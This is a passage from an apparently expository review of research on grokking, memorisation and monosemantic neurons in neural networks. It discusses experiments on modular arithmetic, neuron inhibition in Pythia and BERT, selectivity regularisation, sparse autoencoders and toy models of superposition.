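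It is less clear whether a network needs weight decay to keep the rule. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), a network that had grokked a bracket-matching task kept its accuracy after the researchers turned weight decay off. But *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network that never had weight decay during training. It grokked, then much later lost its ability to generalise. A small amount of weight decay kept test accuracy stable in an otherwise identical run.

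### Model size and the race between two solutions

The efficiency account explains which solution a network eventually ends up with. Whether the network memorises first depends on which solution it learns faster. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that which solution is learned faster changes with model size.

Networks with ample room to memorise the training set still learned the rule for division modulo 113 without any delay, so grokking does not begin as soon as a network is big enough to store its training set. The training set is half the table, or 6,328 entries, and each takes about 6.8 bits to specify, for a total of 43,000 bits. Song and Ye's small transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight, much less than the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured in language models, so about 55,000 weights should be enough to memorise all the entries.

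Song and Ye therefore measured separately how many passes a network needed to memorise an equivalent set of random labels and how many it needed to learn division. Small networks learned division faster than they could memorise the labels. As networks grew, memorising sped up more steeply than learning the rule, so past a certain size memorising was faster, and those larger networks grokked. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the network size at which the two counts were equal predicted the order of the onsets of grokking almost exactly (rank correlation 0.988), but it was typically about 48% larger than the size at which grokking began.

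A larger prime means a bigger table, which takes longer to memorise. Song and Ye's formulas predicted that above a prime of about 168, no size of network would memorise first in all ten training runs. The prediction was roughly right, with five exceptions in total at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. Networks could still learn division at those primes, but they didn't reliably memorise the answers first.

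So a network does not have to memorise the answers before it learns a rule. Larger networks do so because they memorise quickly. It is unclear how far this extends beyond small transformers, because the gap between predicted and actual onset changed with the training settings, and the tests of deeper networks were inconclusive. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* also found that larger models did not generalise sooner, whereas Song and Ye's larger networks needed fewer passes through the training data to learn the rule. These results may conflict because the first analysis included only runs that grokked.

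Some networks appear to memorise without ever learning a general rule. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million steps reached about 98% accuracy on familiar kinds of problem but stayed at 0% on problems that used a combination of numbers left out of training. This was a single run, so a different learning rate or more weight decay might have changed the outcome.

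### Which neurons hold the wrong answers

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, used noisy labels to tell memorised answers from computed ones. They trained a network with 500 neurons in its hidden layer on half of the table for addition modulo 97, about 4,700 sums. They had replaced the answers to 35% of these sums, about 1,650, with random numbers. Without regularisation, the network reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still got nearly all the unseen sums right.

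To find out which neurons did what, Doshi and colleagues measured how concentrated each neuron's weights were on a single frequency. Their measure, the inverse participation ratio, works on weights broken down into waves:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is the share of the weights' total squared strength at one frequency. Weights with all their strength at one frequency score 1. A 90–10 split between two frequencies scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and an even spread over 97 frequencies scores about 0.01. A neuron's score is the average of the scores for its three sets of weights, two for the input numbers and one for the output.

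The neurons fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. When Doshi and colleagues removed the least concentrated neurons first, the network stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorised and stayed accurate on unseen sums. When they removed the most concentrated neurons first, the network lost the general rule but still gave the memorised wrong answers.

The neurons devoted to one frequency computed the general rule, while those that mixed many frequencies stored the noisy labels. If single-feature neurons were a form of memorisation, one would expect nearly the reverse, so specificity by itself can't be a sign of memorisation.

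The result depends on what counts as a feature. A neuron that responded only to the number 41 would be very specific in the ordinary sense, but it would get the lowest possible concentration score, because a single spike breaks down into waves of equal strength at every frequency. Some of the memorising neurons could therefore be specialised in a way that this measure misses. But they could not have stored one wrong answer each, because there were more than three wrong answers for every neuron in the hidden layer.

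Regularisation made the networks drop the stored errors. With strong weight decay, accuracy on the training labels settled near 65%, because the network now gave the true answers to sums with wrong labels. Accuracy on unseen sums reached 100%, and almost all the network's neurons had become concentrated on one frequency. Dropout had a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of neurons during training, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their influence. Too much weight decay destroyed the general rule along with the stored errors.

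Dropping every exception works here because modular addition has no genuine exceptions. On Feldman's long-tailed data, regularisation strong enough to remove memorised errors could also remove memorised correct labels for rare kinds of example.

### How far the two solutions can be separated

The division between neurons is not always this clean. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks with up to 4,097 neurons on addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. They mostly used ReLU neurons, while Doshi and colleagues mostly used neurons that square their input.

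At the highest noise levels, the networks did badly on unseen sums. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The networks had learned the rule even though four out of five labels contradicted it, but the memorised answers had obscured it.

Removing whole neurons helped much less. Liu and Lu ranked the neurons in two ways, by concentration and by the largest effect each could have on the output. Under either ranking, keeping only the top neurons improved test accuracy mainly when few labels were wrong. This suggests that many neurons contribute to the rule at their main frequency and to the memorised answers at their other frequencies. The efficiency account's two competing circuits are therefore a simplification, since they may share neurons in a real network. The number of specialised neurons may also be a poor measure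 of how much a network has memorised.

Filtering by frequency works only if researchers already know that the rule consists of waves. It also separated the memorised labels from the rule less well in a transformer. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output weights cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%.

Liu and Lu also found an exception to Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks learn shared patterns before they fit noise. In the first few passes, their networks fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones. On images of handwritten digits with 5% of the labels wrong, a network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one pass. By the second pass, it matched 6.47% of the wrong labels and 46.29% of the correct ones. They attribute the early lead to updating the weights on the whole training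 set at once, and expect it to weaken or disappear with the small batches that most training uses.

### Grokking in language models

Song and Ye note that small transformers have also grokked questions that combine invented facts. It is harder to establish whether large language models grok during their main training. They usually see each passage about once, so they don't spend a long time repeating data they have already fitted.

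Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights, using ten copies saved at different points in training. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed low, and they measured generalisation by benchmark scores after brief further training on following instructions. These scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many passages, and maths and coding scores required more memorised passages than common-sense scores did. OLMoE sends each input through a selection of specialised subnetworks, and these routes became more alike across passages as training went on.

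This is weak evidence for grokking. Because the model trains on most text only once, its loss on a passage can become low before it has trained on that passage. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but still call the low loss memorisation, whereas in the original experiments low loss on unseen examples was the sign of generalisation. Li and colleagues also concentrated on benchmark questions that the model answered consistently by the end of training, which makes a late rise in accuracy more likely to appear. The results show that benchmark performance can keep improving after the loss on some training text has levelled off, but not that a general rule replaces stored answers.

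*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the original design. The researchers gave three models, with between 35 and 130 million weights, five kinds of grammatical test and divided the examples by whether the relevant phrases had appeared in the training text. All three models became accurate on phrases from the training text before they improved on new ones. This is the order one would expect if they learned particular phrases first and a grammatical rule later. But phrases that never appear in a large body of text may also contain rarer words, which a model would learn later in any case.

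## The claim that monosemantic neurons are rote memory

In Doshi and colleagues' arithmetic networks, the neurons devoted to a single frequency computed the rule, while the less specialised ones stored the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite about networks in general. They started from emergence, the rapid improvement some models show once they reach a certain size. Earlier work seemed to show that monosemantic neurons become rarer as models grow, and Wang and colleagues hypothesised that this is one reason larger models do better. If so, discouraging such neurons in a small network should give it some of the advantages of a large one.

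The connection with memory comes from an analogy in their appendix, which compares a small network to a pupil and a large one to an adult. Rote learning helps the pupil with simple problems but hinders the adult on complex ones. The analogy explains what the researchers expected to find, but it isn't evidence that a neuron with a single feature stores anything about particular training examples.

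### The French neuron

The hypothesis draws on a study of real language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched seven models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, for neurons that respond to particular features. The models belong to the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text at different sizes. The search covered more than 100 features, including the language of a passage, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a person.

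Their method, sparse probing, trains a probe that can use only a few neurons. If a probe with access to just one neuron can tell French text from text in other languages, that neuron may be a French neuron. The researchers found several convincing cases, mostly in the middle layers. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron responded to it only in Go code.

They then silenced some of these neurons by fixing their output at zero. In the smallest model, silencing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%. In the largest, it raised the loss by only 0.2%. The loss on text in other languages barely changed.

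Silencing one neuron did 40 times less damage in the largest model than in the smallest, but this doesn't necessarily mean that monosemantic neurons matter less in large models. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons and the smallest about 12,000, so the damage shrank about as much as one neuron's share of the network. A large model may also have several neurons that respond to French, so that the others make up for the loss of one.

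Silencing the neuron also made predictions worse at both model sizes. If French neurons hindered a large model, silencing them should help. But predicting French text isn't a complex reasoning task, so this result doesn't test the hypothesis's claim about reasoning.

The study's other results don't show a simple decline either. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons on average. Single neurons in larger models represented some features better, such as programming languages and facts about people, but their representation of parts of speech changed little.

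Some features may also split as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and capitals used for emphasis in online posts. No single neuron in the larger model would then match a probe for capital letters well, even though the neurons had become more specialised. Anyone who counted neurons for a fixed list of broad features could mistake this for the disappearance of monosemantic neurons.

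It is hard to be sure that a neuron is monosemantic. In a test set, one neuron distinguished research paper titles from other text almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues counted all its activations, paper titles accounted for less than half. Most of the rest came from section titles, which were too rare in the test set to affect the result. They also warn that they studied only one family of models, all much smaller than the largest of the time.

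### Scoring a neuron by its unusual activations

Probing needs a list of features to look for. Wang and colleagues wanted to find monosemantic neurons during training without one, so they proposed a score that uses only the neuron's own activations:

score = (z − mean)² / variance

Here z is the neuron's activation on the current input. The mean and variance describe its activations across many inputs, and the training program can update them with little computation as new inputs arrive. The idea is that a neuron that responds to one feature stays near its usual level most of the time and jumps when that feature appears.

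Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, and the current input produces an activation of 7. The squared difference from the mean is 36, and dividing that by the variance gives a score of 9. An activation of 3 would score 1.

The score depends heavily on how rare a feature is. If an idealised neuron outputs 1 for a share p of the inputs and 0 for the rest, its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its score when active is (1 − p)/p.

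| What the neuron responds to | Share of inputs | Score when active |
|---|---|---|
| French, in a collection with little French | 1% | 99 |
| French, in a collection that is half French | 50% | 1 |
| Computer code | 10% | 9 |
| Three unrelated features that never occur together | 1% each | 32 |
| One memorised passage | 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| Any text in a very rare language | 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 |

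The French neuron's score falls from 99 to 1 when the collection changes, although the neuron is the same. The neuron with three unrelated features is polysemantic, yet it scores higher than the monosemantic code neuron. In the last two rows, a neuron that has memorised one passage gets the same score as a neuron that recognises a whole language, including new sentences.

A high score therefore means that an activation is unusually far from the neuron's average. It doesn't show that the neuron responds to only one feature, or that it has memorised anything. The score also describes a neuron's activation on a particular input, not the neuron in general, because every neuron's score averages 1 over the inputs used to calculate its mean and variance.

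A neuron whose activation follows a plain cosine wave has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, so its score on Wang and colleagues' measure can never exceed 2. A neuron that specialises in one frequency may therefore not look monosemantic by this measure, so the grokking experiments don't directly test the neurons that the measure picks out.

### Why silencing a neuron can strengthen it

Wang and colleagues realised that replacing a high-scoring neuron's activation with its mean, the obvious way to inhibit it, can make the neuron more active if done during training. In the example above, the rest of the network would receive 1 instead of 7. If the correct answer depends on the high value, the network's error rises, and training changes the weights to increase the neuron's activation, from 7 to 8 in their illustration.

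The arithmetic is easier to follow if one writes the replacement as the subtraction of a constant:

value passed on = z − 6

When z is 7, the value passed on is 1. Suppose the error would fall if that value rose to 2. The constant stays fixed while training calculates the change, so the only way to get 2 is to raise z to 8.

Their alternative, reverse deactivation, passes on the same value but reverses the effect of changing z. With the same numbers, one can write it as:

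value passed on = 8 − z

An activation of 7 again gives 1, but to get 2, training now has to lower z to 6, the value in the paper's illustration. Training that would have strengthened the neuron now weakens it, and the rest of the network has to learn to work without its strong response.

This works as intended only when a higher value would have reduced the error. If a value below 1 would have been better, the reversed sign would push z up. The method therefore depends on the network making good use of its unusual activations, and it trains the network not to rely on them.

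Weakening a neuron's response to a feature may lead other neurons to help represent it, as Wang and colleagues hoped, or the network may represent the feature less well. The score can fall in either case, so a lower score doesn't show which one happened.

### Small gains on language and images

Wang and colleagues tested the method on language, images and rainfall. For language, they used BERT, a model Google released in 2018, and GLUE, a set of short tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's average score rose from 79.6 to 80.2 with inhibition, and to 80.5 after the researchers tuned the method's settings.

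The method raised the accuracy of Swin-B, a transformer that classifies photographs, from 85.1% to 85.2%, a difference of one image in a thousand. It also improved rainfall forecasts, but forecasting rainfall doesn't test reasoning.

These experiments keep the network's size the same, so a gain can't come from extra weights. The more closely the two versions match in other respects, the more likely it is that the inhibition caused the gain.

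The BERT comparison is imperfect because the researchers took the baseline of 79.6 from the paper that introduced BERT instead of fine-tuning an unmodified copy alongside the modified one. Differences in software or training settings could therefore account for some of the 0.6-point gain. The further rise to 80.5 came from a search over settings, which gave the modified model extra chances at a high score.

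Chance is another possible explanation. Fine-tuning the same model twice can give different results, because the starting weights of newly added layers and the order of the examples are random. Wang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the rainfall task. They also report t-tests, which compare a difference with the variation in the data, but these tests average over tasks or model sizes. Such tests can show that the modified version tends to do better across tasks, but not how much each score would change if the researchers trained the same network again. They also can't correct for a difference in training settings that affects every task.

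The 0.1-point gain on images is too small to support a theory about why large models reason better. The gain on GLUE is larger, but GLUE tests short judgements about language that don't require long chains of dependent steps.

It also raises a problem for the hypothesis. If monosemantic neurons help small networks on simple tasks, one might expect inhibiting them in BERT to lower its GLUE score. A defender could reply that inhibition during training gives other neurons time to take over, whereas silencing a neuron in a finished network does not. But that reply weakens the case that monosemantic neurons have a special role in simple tasks, because silencing any useful neuron in a finished network would do some damage.

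### Inhibition during the main training

Wang and colleagues presented their idea as a conjecture, and their language and image tests used fairly small networks. But emergence concerns large models, which develop much of their ability during pretraining, the long main phase of training before fine-tuning. In a 2025 follow-up, the group acknowledged this gap and tested inhibition while pretraining Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion weights.

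The original method didn't transfer well to this setting. It was slow to find the monosemantic neurons in a large model and not very effective at inhibiting them. The researchers therefore used an adjustable cut-off to choose the neurons and replaced reverse deactivation with a penalty:

total loss = prediction loss + strength × penalty on the chosen neurons

This resembles weight decay, except that the penalty applies to unusual activations rather than large weights. Training can keep a strong activation if it reduces the prediction loss by more than the penalty adds. The researchers set the inhibition rate at 2%, so the method targeted only a small part of the network. They concluded that the method worked at these sizes and required little enough computation to use in pretraining.

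They trained the models for only a tenth of a full Pythia run, or about 14,300 of 143,000 steps (some 30 billion tokens). Results at that point may not hold for a finished model. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of five Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million weights, and followed them throughout training. Accuracy fell at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million. A method that helps at step 14,300 could prevent that later fall, make it worse or have no effect on it.

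The copies also show how much two runs can differ by chance. They had the same design and source text, but different random starting weights and a different arrangement of the text. Their overall accuracy was usually similar, but their individual answers differed more. Agreement between copies of the same size was typically about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At 410 million weights, two of the ten runs became unstable and ended with unusually low accuracy. A comparison between one ordinary run and one with inhibition could therefore be badly misleading if either was unstable.

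The benchmark closest to a reasoning test was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that usually have four possible answers. The follow-up's models scored between 0.17 and 0.24 with or without inhibition, while guessing would give about 0.25. The scores therefore can't show whether monosemantic neurons impair reasoning. Full-length training wouldn't have solved this for the smaller models, since Van der Wal and colleagues found that all their models, which had up to 410 million weights, did no better than chance on ARC-Challenge.

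A model can score below chance on this test because the test includes only questions that two simple programs got wrong. One program searched for matching text, and the other used how often words occur together. A small language model that relies on similar word associations will often choose the same wrong answers. If inhibition weakened those associations, the score could rise from 0.17 towards the chance score of 0.25 only because the model's choices had become more random. A rise within this range is therefore not necessarily an improvement in reasoning.

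### Whether these neurons memorise

The French neuron doesn't appear to store verbatim text, labels or facts from particular training examples, as rote memory would. It responds to French text in general, and sometimes to a French name in a passage in another language.

The same study found more specific information stored in polysemantic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recognise 21 compound expressions, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Many neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly, responding to "social security" but not to other phrases containing "social" or "security". But on a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases.

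The model can still recognise each expression by combining several of these neurons. Three neurons that all respond to "social security" may respond to few of the same other expressions, so their combined activation is highest when "social security" appears. In the researchers' example, adding the three activations separated "social security" almost completely from everything else. Sharing neurons causes little confusion because only one such expression can occur at a given point in the text.

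Recognising a common phrase differs from reciting a training passage, and it is useful on new text too. But the polysemantic neurons look, if anything, more like a store of particular items than the monosemantic ones do.

Another likely reason a network dedicates a neuron to a feature is that the feature is useful and hard to combine with others. Whether a passage is in French, for example, affects the prediction of nearly every word in it. This feature also occurs together with many others, so sharing its neuron would cause frequent interference. In experiments with toy models, the most important features tended to get neurons of their own.

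This might count against the claim that monosemantic neurons impair reasoning. A problem with several dependent steps may require the network to keep several intermediate results active at once, which is when results that share neurons interfere most with each other. The argument is speculative, since a large network may have room to keep these results apart without giving each its own neuron.

Another argument for inhibiting monosemanticity doesn't involve memory. Gurnee and colleagues think superposition is important to the success of language models and doubt that models without it would be competitive. Encouraging a small network to share its neurons among features could help it represent more of them. Yan and colleagues, however, argue that training should encourage monosemanticity.

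Inhibition may also help simply because it makes training harder. Dropout, for example, can improve accuracy without targeting any particular kind of neuron. Inhibiting the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much of any gain comes from this general effect and how much from choosing high-scoring neurons.

None of these explanations rules out that some high-scoring neurons do memorise. A neuron that responded to only one training passage would get an extremely high score, and the method would tend to inhibit it. But a rise in accuracy on held-out data can't show whether this happened, because it could have many other causes.

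Researchers could test the claim more directly. For a classifier, they could compare training and test accuracy with and without inhibition, since the gap between training and test accuracy equals Feldman's average memorisation score. For Pythia, whose training text is public, they could count the training passages each model recites. If inhibition reduced recitation but had little effect on predictions for new text, that would be evidence that the neurons stored particular passages.

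The claim about reasoning needs a test that varies the number of dependent steps, which GLUE, photograph classification and rainfall forecasting don't do. If monosemantic neurons hinder a network on complex problems in particular, inhibiting them should help more on questions with four dependent steps than on questions with one, when the network and the stored facts are the same.

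## Experiments on whether specialised neurons help or hurt

Researchers can test whether specialised neurons do harm by changing only how specialised the neurons become during training. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) both reduced and increased specialisation in networks that classify images.

### Training for and against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos scored each neuron by how strongly it prefers one category of image:

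selectivity = (highest − rest) / (highest + rest)

Here "highest" is the neuron's average activation for its favourite category, and "rest" is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 0.6 for cats and 0.2 for everything else scores 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. One that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every category scores 0. (Strictly, each "neuron" here is a set of neurons looking for the same pattern in different parts of the image.)

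They then made the average score part of what training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss − α × average selectivity

Training rewards selectivity when α is positive and discourages it when α is negative. The researchers trained every version 20 times from different random starting points, so chance is a much less likely explanation for their results than it is for Wang and colleagues' tests of inhibition.

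| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5 points lower |
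| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1 point lower |

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, the drop was detectable at the weakest setting tested, and accuracy fell to about 25% at a strong setting.

The penalty mostly removed selectivity instead of moving it from single neurons to combinations of neurons. If two neurons each respond weakly to cats and to something else, neither looks selective, but their sum might be. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two layers they examined, where it barely changed.

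This experiment is the best evidence that specialisation can make a network perform worse, although only one of the three networks improved. It is weaker evidence about monosemantic neurons, because it mostly reduced selectivity that was already mild. A score of 0.35 means a neuron responds about twice as strongly to its top category as to the rest, and 0.22 means about 1.6 times as strongly.

Scoring neurons by image category can also miss those that specialise in a feature shared by several categories. A neuron that detects fur, for example, responds to cats, dogs and horses alike. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026), which also scores neurons by image category, lists as a limitation that this can miss textures and parts of objects.

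### What removing neurons shows

Leavitt and Morcos changed the training because earlier studies, which removed neurons from trained networks, had contradicted each other. Morcos had led one of these studies, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). A "single direction" is the activation of one neuron or of a fixed combination of neurons. Networks that had memorised a larger number of noisy labels lost accuracy sooner as the researchers removed directions, which suggests that memorising networks depend more on each direction.

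This result is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because a network can depend heavily on each neuron even if none is specialised. In Doshi and colleagues' arithmetic networks, there were more than three wrong answers for every neuron. If neurons share the storage of many answers, removing one neuron can damage several answers. The 2018 study also found that networks with more selective neurons generalised no better, and sometimes worse.

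Other researchers removed many neurons together and concluded that selectivity was useful. Another group found that removing selective neurons lowered accuracy on some categories and raised it on others, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Leavitt and Morcos point out that removal can mislead because other neurons may do the same job as the one removed. Removal also tests a network that has already learned to rely on the neuron, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn such a neuron.

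Removing neurons is better suited to the narrower question of whether a trained network uses its specialised neurons, provided there is a matched control. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, ran such a test on words with two meanings, such as "bank". They found neurons in the language model GPT-2 that responded to one meaning and not the other, and silenced 142 at a time by fixing them at their average activation. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse.

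Silencing the neurons for one meaning raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Silencing the neurons for the other meaning raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on sentences with the first. Silencing the same number of random neurons slightly lowered perplexity on both kinds of sentence. This supports the claim that specialised neurons help with simple tasks, at least in a small model and for 53 words. As with the French neuron, the effect was less distinct in larger models. Silencing specialised neurons changed predictions 3 to 5 times as much as silencing the control groups in models with up to 345 million weights, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion.

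### Noisy labels and scarce data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, challenged the belief that monosemantic features reduce accuracy. They froze a network that had been trained on images without labels, then trained a simple classifier on its features. They compared ordinary features with two kinds that were more monosemantic. One kind came from a sparse autoencoder, an added network that rewrites the activations as a list with only a few nonzero entries. The other came from training the original network with a rule that set negative feature values to zero, so each feature tended to respond to images of a single category.

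They then gave some of the classifier's training images wrong labels. On ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, test accuracy was as follows:

| Share of labels wrong | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

With clean labels, the monosemantic features performed about as well as the others. Their advantage grew as the labels got worse, and adding noise to the test images instead produced the same pattern.

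Their fine-tuning experiment bears more directly on memorisation. They trained the whole network with and without the non-negative rule, on as little as 10% of the labelled images. The rule lowered accuracy on the training images and raised it on held-out images, by 3.9 points when training used 10% of the labelled images. This narrowed the gap between training and held-out accuracy, so by Feldman's measure the network with more monosemantic features had memorised fewer labels. If such features were a form of label memorisation, the gap should have widened.

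The non-negative rule makes features monosemantic, but it also throws away every negative value, which may leave the network less able to fit its training set. So the experiment can't show that monosemanticity itself reduced the memorising.

A small calculation in the same paper suggests why noise matters. Suppose an input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and a network must tell which is larger but can pass on only one number. A monosemantic network passes on x₁, while a polysemantic one passes on x₁ − x₂, which is positive exactly when x₁ is larger. With clean labels, the polysemantic number separates the two classes better because it carries information about both features. But noisy labels weaken its separation more, and Zhang and colleagues proved that once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the monosemantic number separates the classes at least as well. They measured separation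 by comparing the distance between the class averages with the spread within each class.

Specialised neurons can also reduce the amount of data a network needs. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial data in 25 clusters, where a different input variable determined the answer in each cluster. Similarly, if the task were to identify insect pests, wing shape might determine the answer for moths and jaw size for beetles. The networks received no cluster labels.

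Many neurons nonetheless came to combine the variable that identified one cluster with the variable that mattered in that cluster. Of the active ReLU neurons, 16% specialised in this way, and about two thirds of those got more than half of their total squared activation from their own cluster. When one part of each neuron multiplied another, 44% specialised, and 96% of those got more than half from their own cluster.

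With one or two clusters, the networks did about as well as a rival method that looks for a single set of useful variables for all the data, but they outperformed it as the number of clusters grew. The researchers also proved, for a simplified case, that the number of examples a network needs can grow as a fixed power of the number of clusters, while the number needed by the rival kind of method grows faster than any fixed power. These results compare two methods, not the same network with and without specialised neurons. They do describe how a neuron can be both specialised and general, since a neuron for beetles is useless for moths but applies to beetles the network has never seen.

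### Model size and preference training

Yan and colleagues checked whether monosemantic neurons really become rarer as language models grow. They used a proxy proposed by Gurnee and colleagues, which multiplies a neuron's bias (the constant added to the sum of its weighted inputs) by the overall size of its incoming weights. In theory, the product falls as more features share the neuron.

Monosemanticity showed no steady trend with model size. Among the Pythia models, the one with 410 million weights looked more monosemantic than the one with 6.9 billion, but the 1-billion model looked less so than the 1.4-billion one. The two largest GPT-2 models scored higher than a smaller one, while GPT-Neo, a related model with 2.7 billion weights, scored lower than all three. Yan and colleagues add that the models differ in their data and training, so comparing them may not be reliable.

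A model's design may affect how specialised its neurons are more than its size does. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) examined language models that, like OLMoE, are built from many specialised subnetworks. A probe limited to one neuron often came close to the best possible score on these models, while the same kind of probe did poorly on conventional models.

Within a single model, Yan and colleagues found a positive link between their measures and performance. They studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred one. In GPT-2 models, this training raised the bias-and-weights proxy in the earlier layers and lowered it in later ones. Their Llama models have no biases, so there they used a different measure:

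decorrelation = 1 − similarity between the activations for different inputs

Preference training also increased decorrelation, and adding a small penalty increased it further. On prompts likely to draw out toxic text, the penalty raised the share of answers that GPT-3.5 judged acceptable from 44% to 56% for Llama 2 7B and from 30% to 43% for its chat version. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose only from 56% to 57%, while a standard penalty that encourages sparse activations reached 58%.

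Decorrelation is a poor guide to whether neurons are monosemantic. Suppose French text produces the activations (1, 0) in two neurons and computer code produces (0, 1). Each neuron responds to one feature, the two lists have a similarity of zero, and decorrelation is 1. If French instead produces (0.71, 0.71) and code produces (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both features, but decorrelation is still 1. Yan and colleagues' penalty clearly improved these models' answers, perhaps because it reduced overfitting to a small set of preferences, as they suggest. It is much less clear whether the penalty improved the answers by making neurons more monosemantic.

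### Toy models with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, but researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the data. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features, with about eight present at a time, into 64 numbers and trained small networks to recover the original features. They scored each neuron by the share of its total activation that came from its strongest feature, and counted it as monosemantic if that share was above 99.9%.

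Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending only on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the run with the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and 5 had two. Jermyn and colleagues could get a similar outcome at any learning rate by starting the biases at about −1. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive unless its input is strong, so weak interference from other features doesn't activate it.

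The effect of monosemanticity on performance depended on the number of neurons. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse. With more than 512, enough for every feature to have its own neuron, they did slightly better. They also had lower loss in a harder task that required the absolute value of each feature. When the typical input contained more features than the 64 numbers could represent, monosemantic neurons nearly disappeared. In these models, sharing neurons between features seems to help mainly when there are too few neurons.

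Jermyn and colleagues generated fresh data for every training step, so no example was repeated and none of the monosemantic neurons could have been memorising examples. A network can therefore form hundreds of single-feature neurons even when storing information about particular examples has no benefit.

Henighan and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a network has very few neurons for storing examples. Their two-neuron models, described earlier, arranged the training examples as the corners of a polygon when the training set was small. A polygon can have far more than two corners, so the examples shared both neurons. With unlimited numerical precision, two neurons could hold any number of suitably distinct examples.

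The researchers asked how a language model recites text verbatim. The model could in principle dedicate one neuron to each memorised passage, but they call this extremely inefficient. Because a model recites only one passage at a time, memorised passages can share neurons with little interference. By this reasoning, memorised text is among the last things a network should reserve a neuron for.

The models stored the individual examples from small training sets and learned general features from large ones. With training sets of intermediate size, they did neither cleanly, and their error on new data was higher than with less data. This is a form of double descent, in which test error rises before it falls as a model or its training set grows. In the original experiments, the intermediate stage ran from about 700 to 5,000 examples. Jermyn repeated the work and found the same stages, but his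 intermediate stage ran from about 100 to 20,000 examples. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference.

Jermyn also tested what determines when models begin to learn general features. It depended on how often each feature occurred, with learning starting once each had appeared roughly ten times. Stronger weight decay did not change this point. In another test, he repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The model learned four general features and stored the repeated example instead of the fifth feature it would otherwise have learned.

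In this small case, memorising clearly displaced something general. But the memorised example had no neuron to itself, so discouraging monosemantic neurons wouldn't have prevented the displacement. Stored examples and general features can compete for the same space even when every neuron is shared.

### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made neurons simpler by removing most of the connections between them. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with few connections has less opportunity to take part in many unrelated computations.

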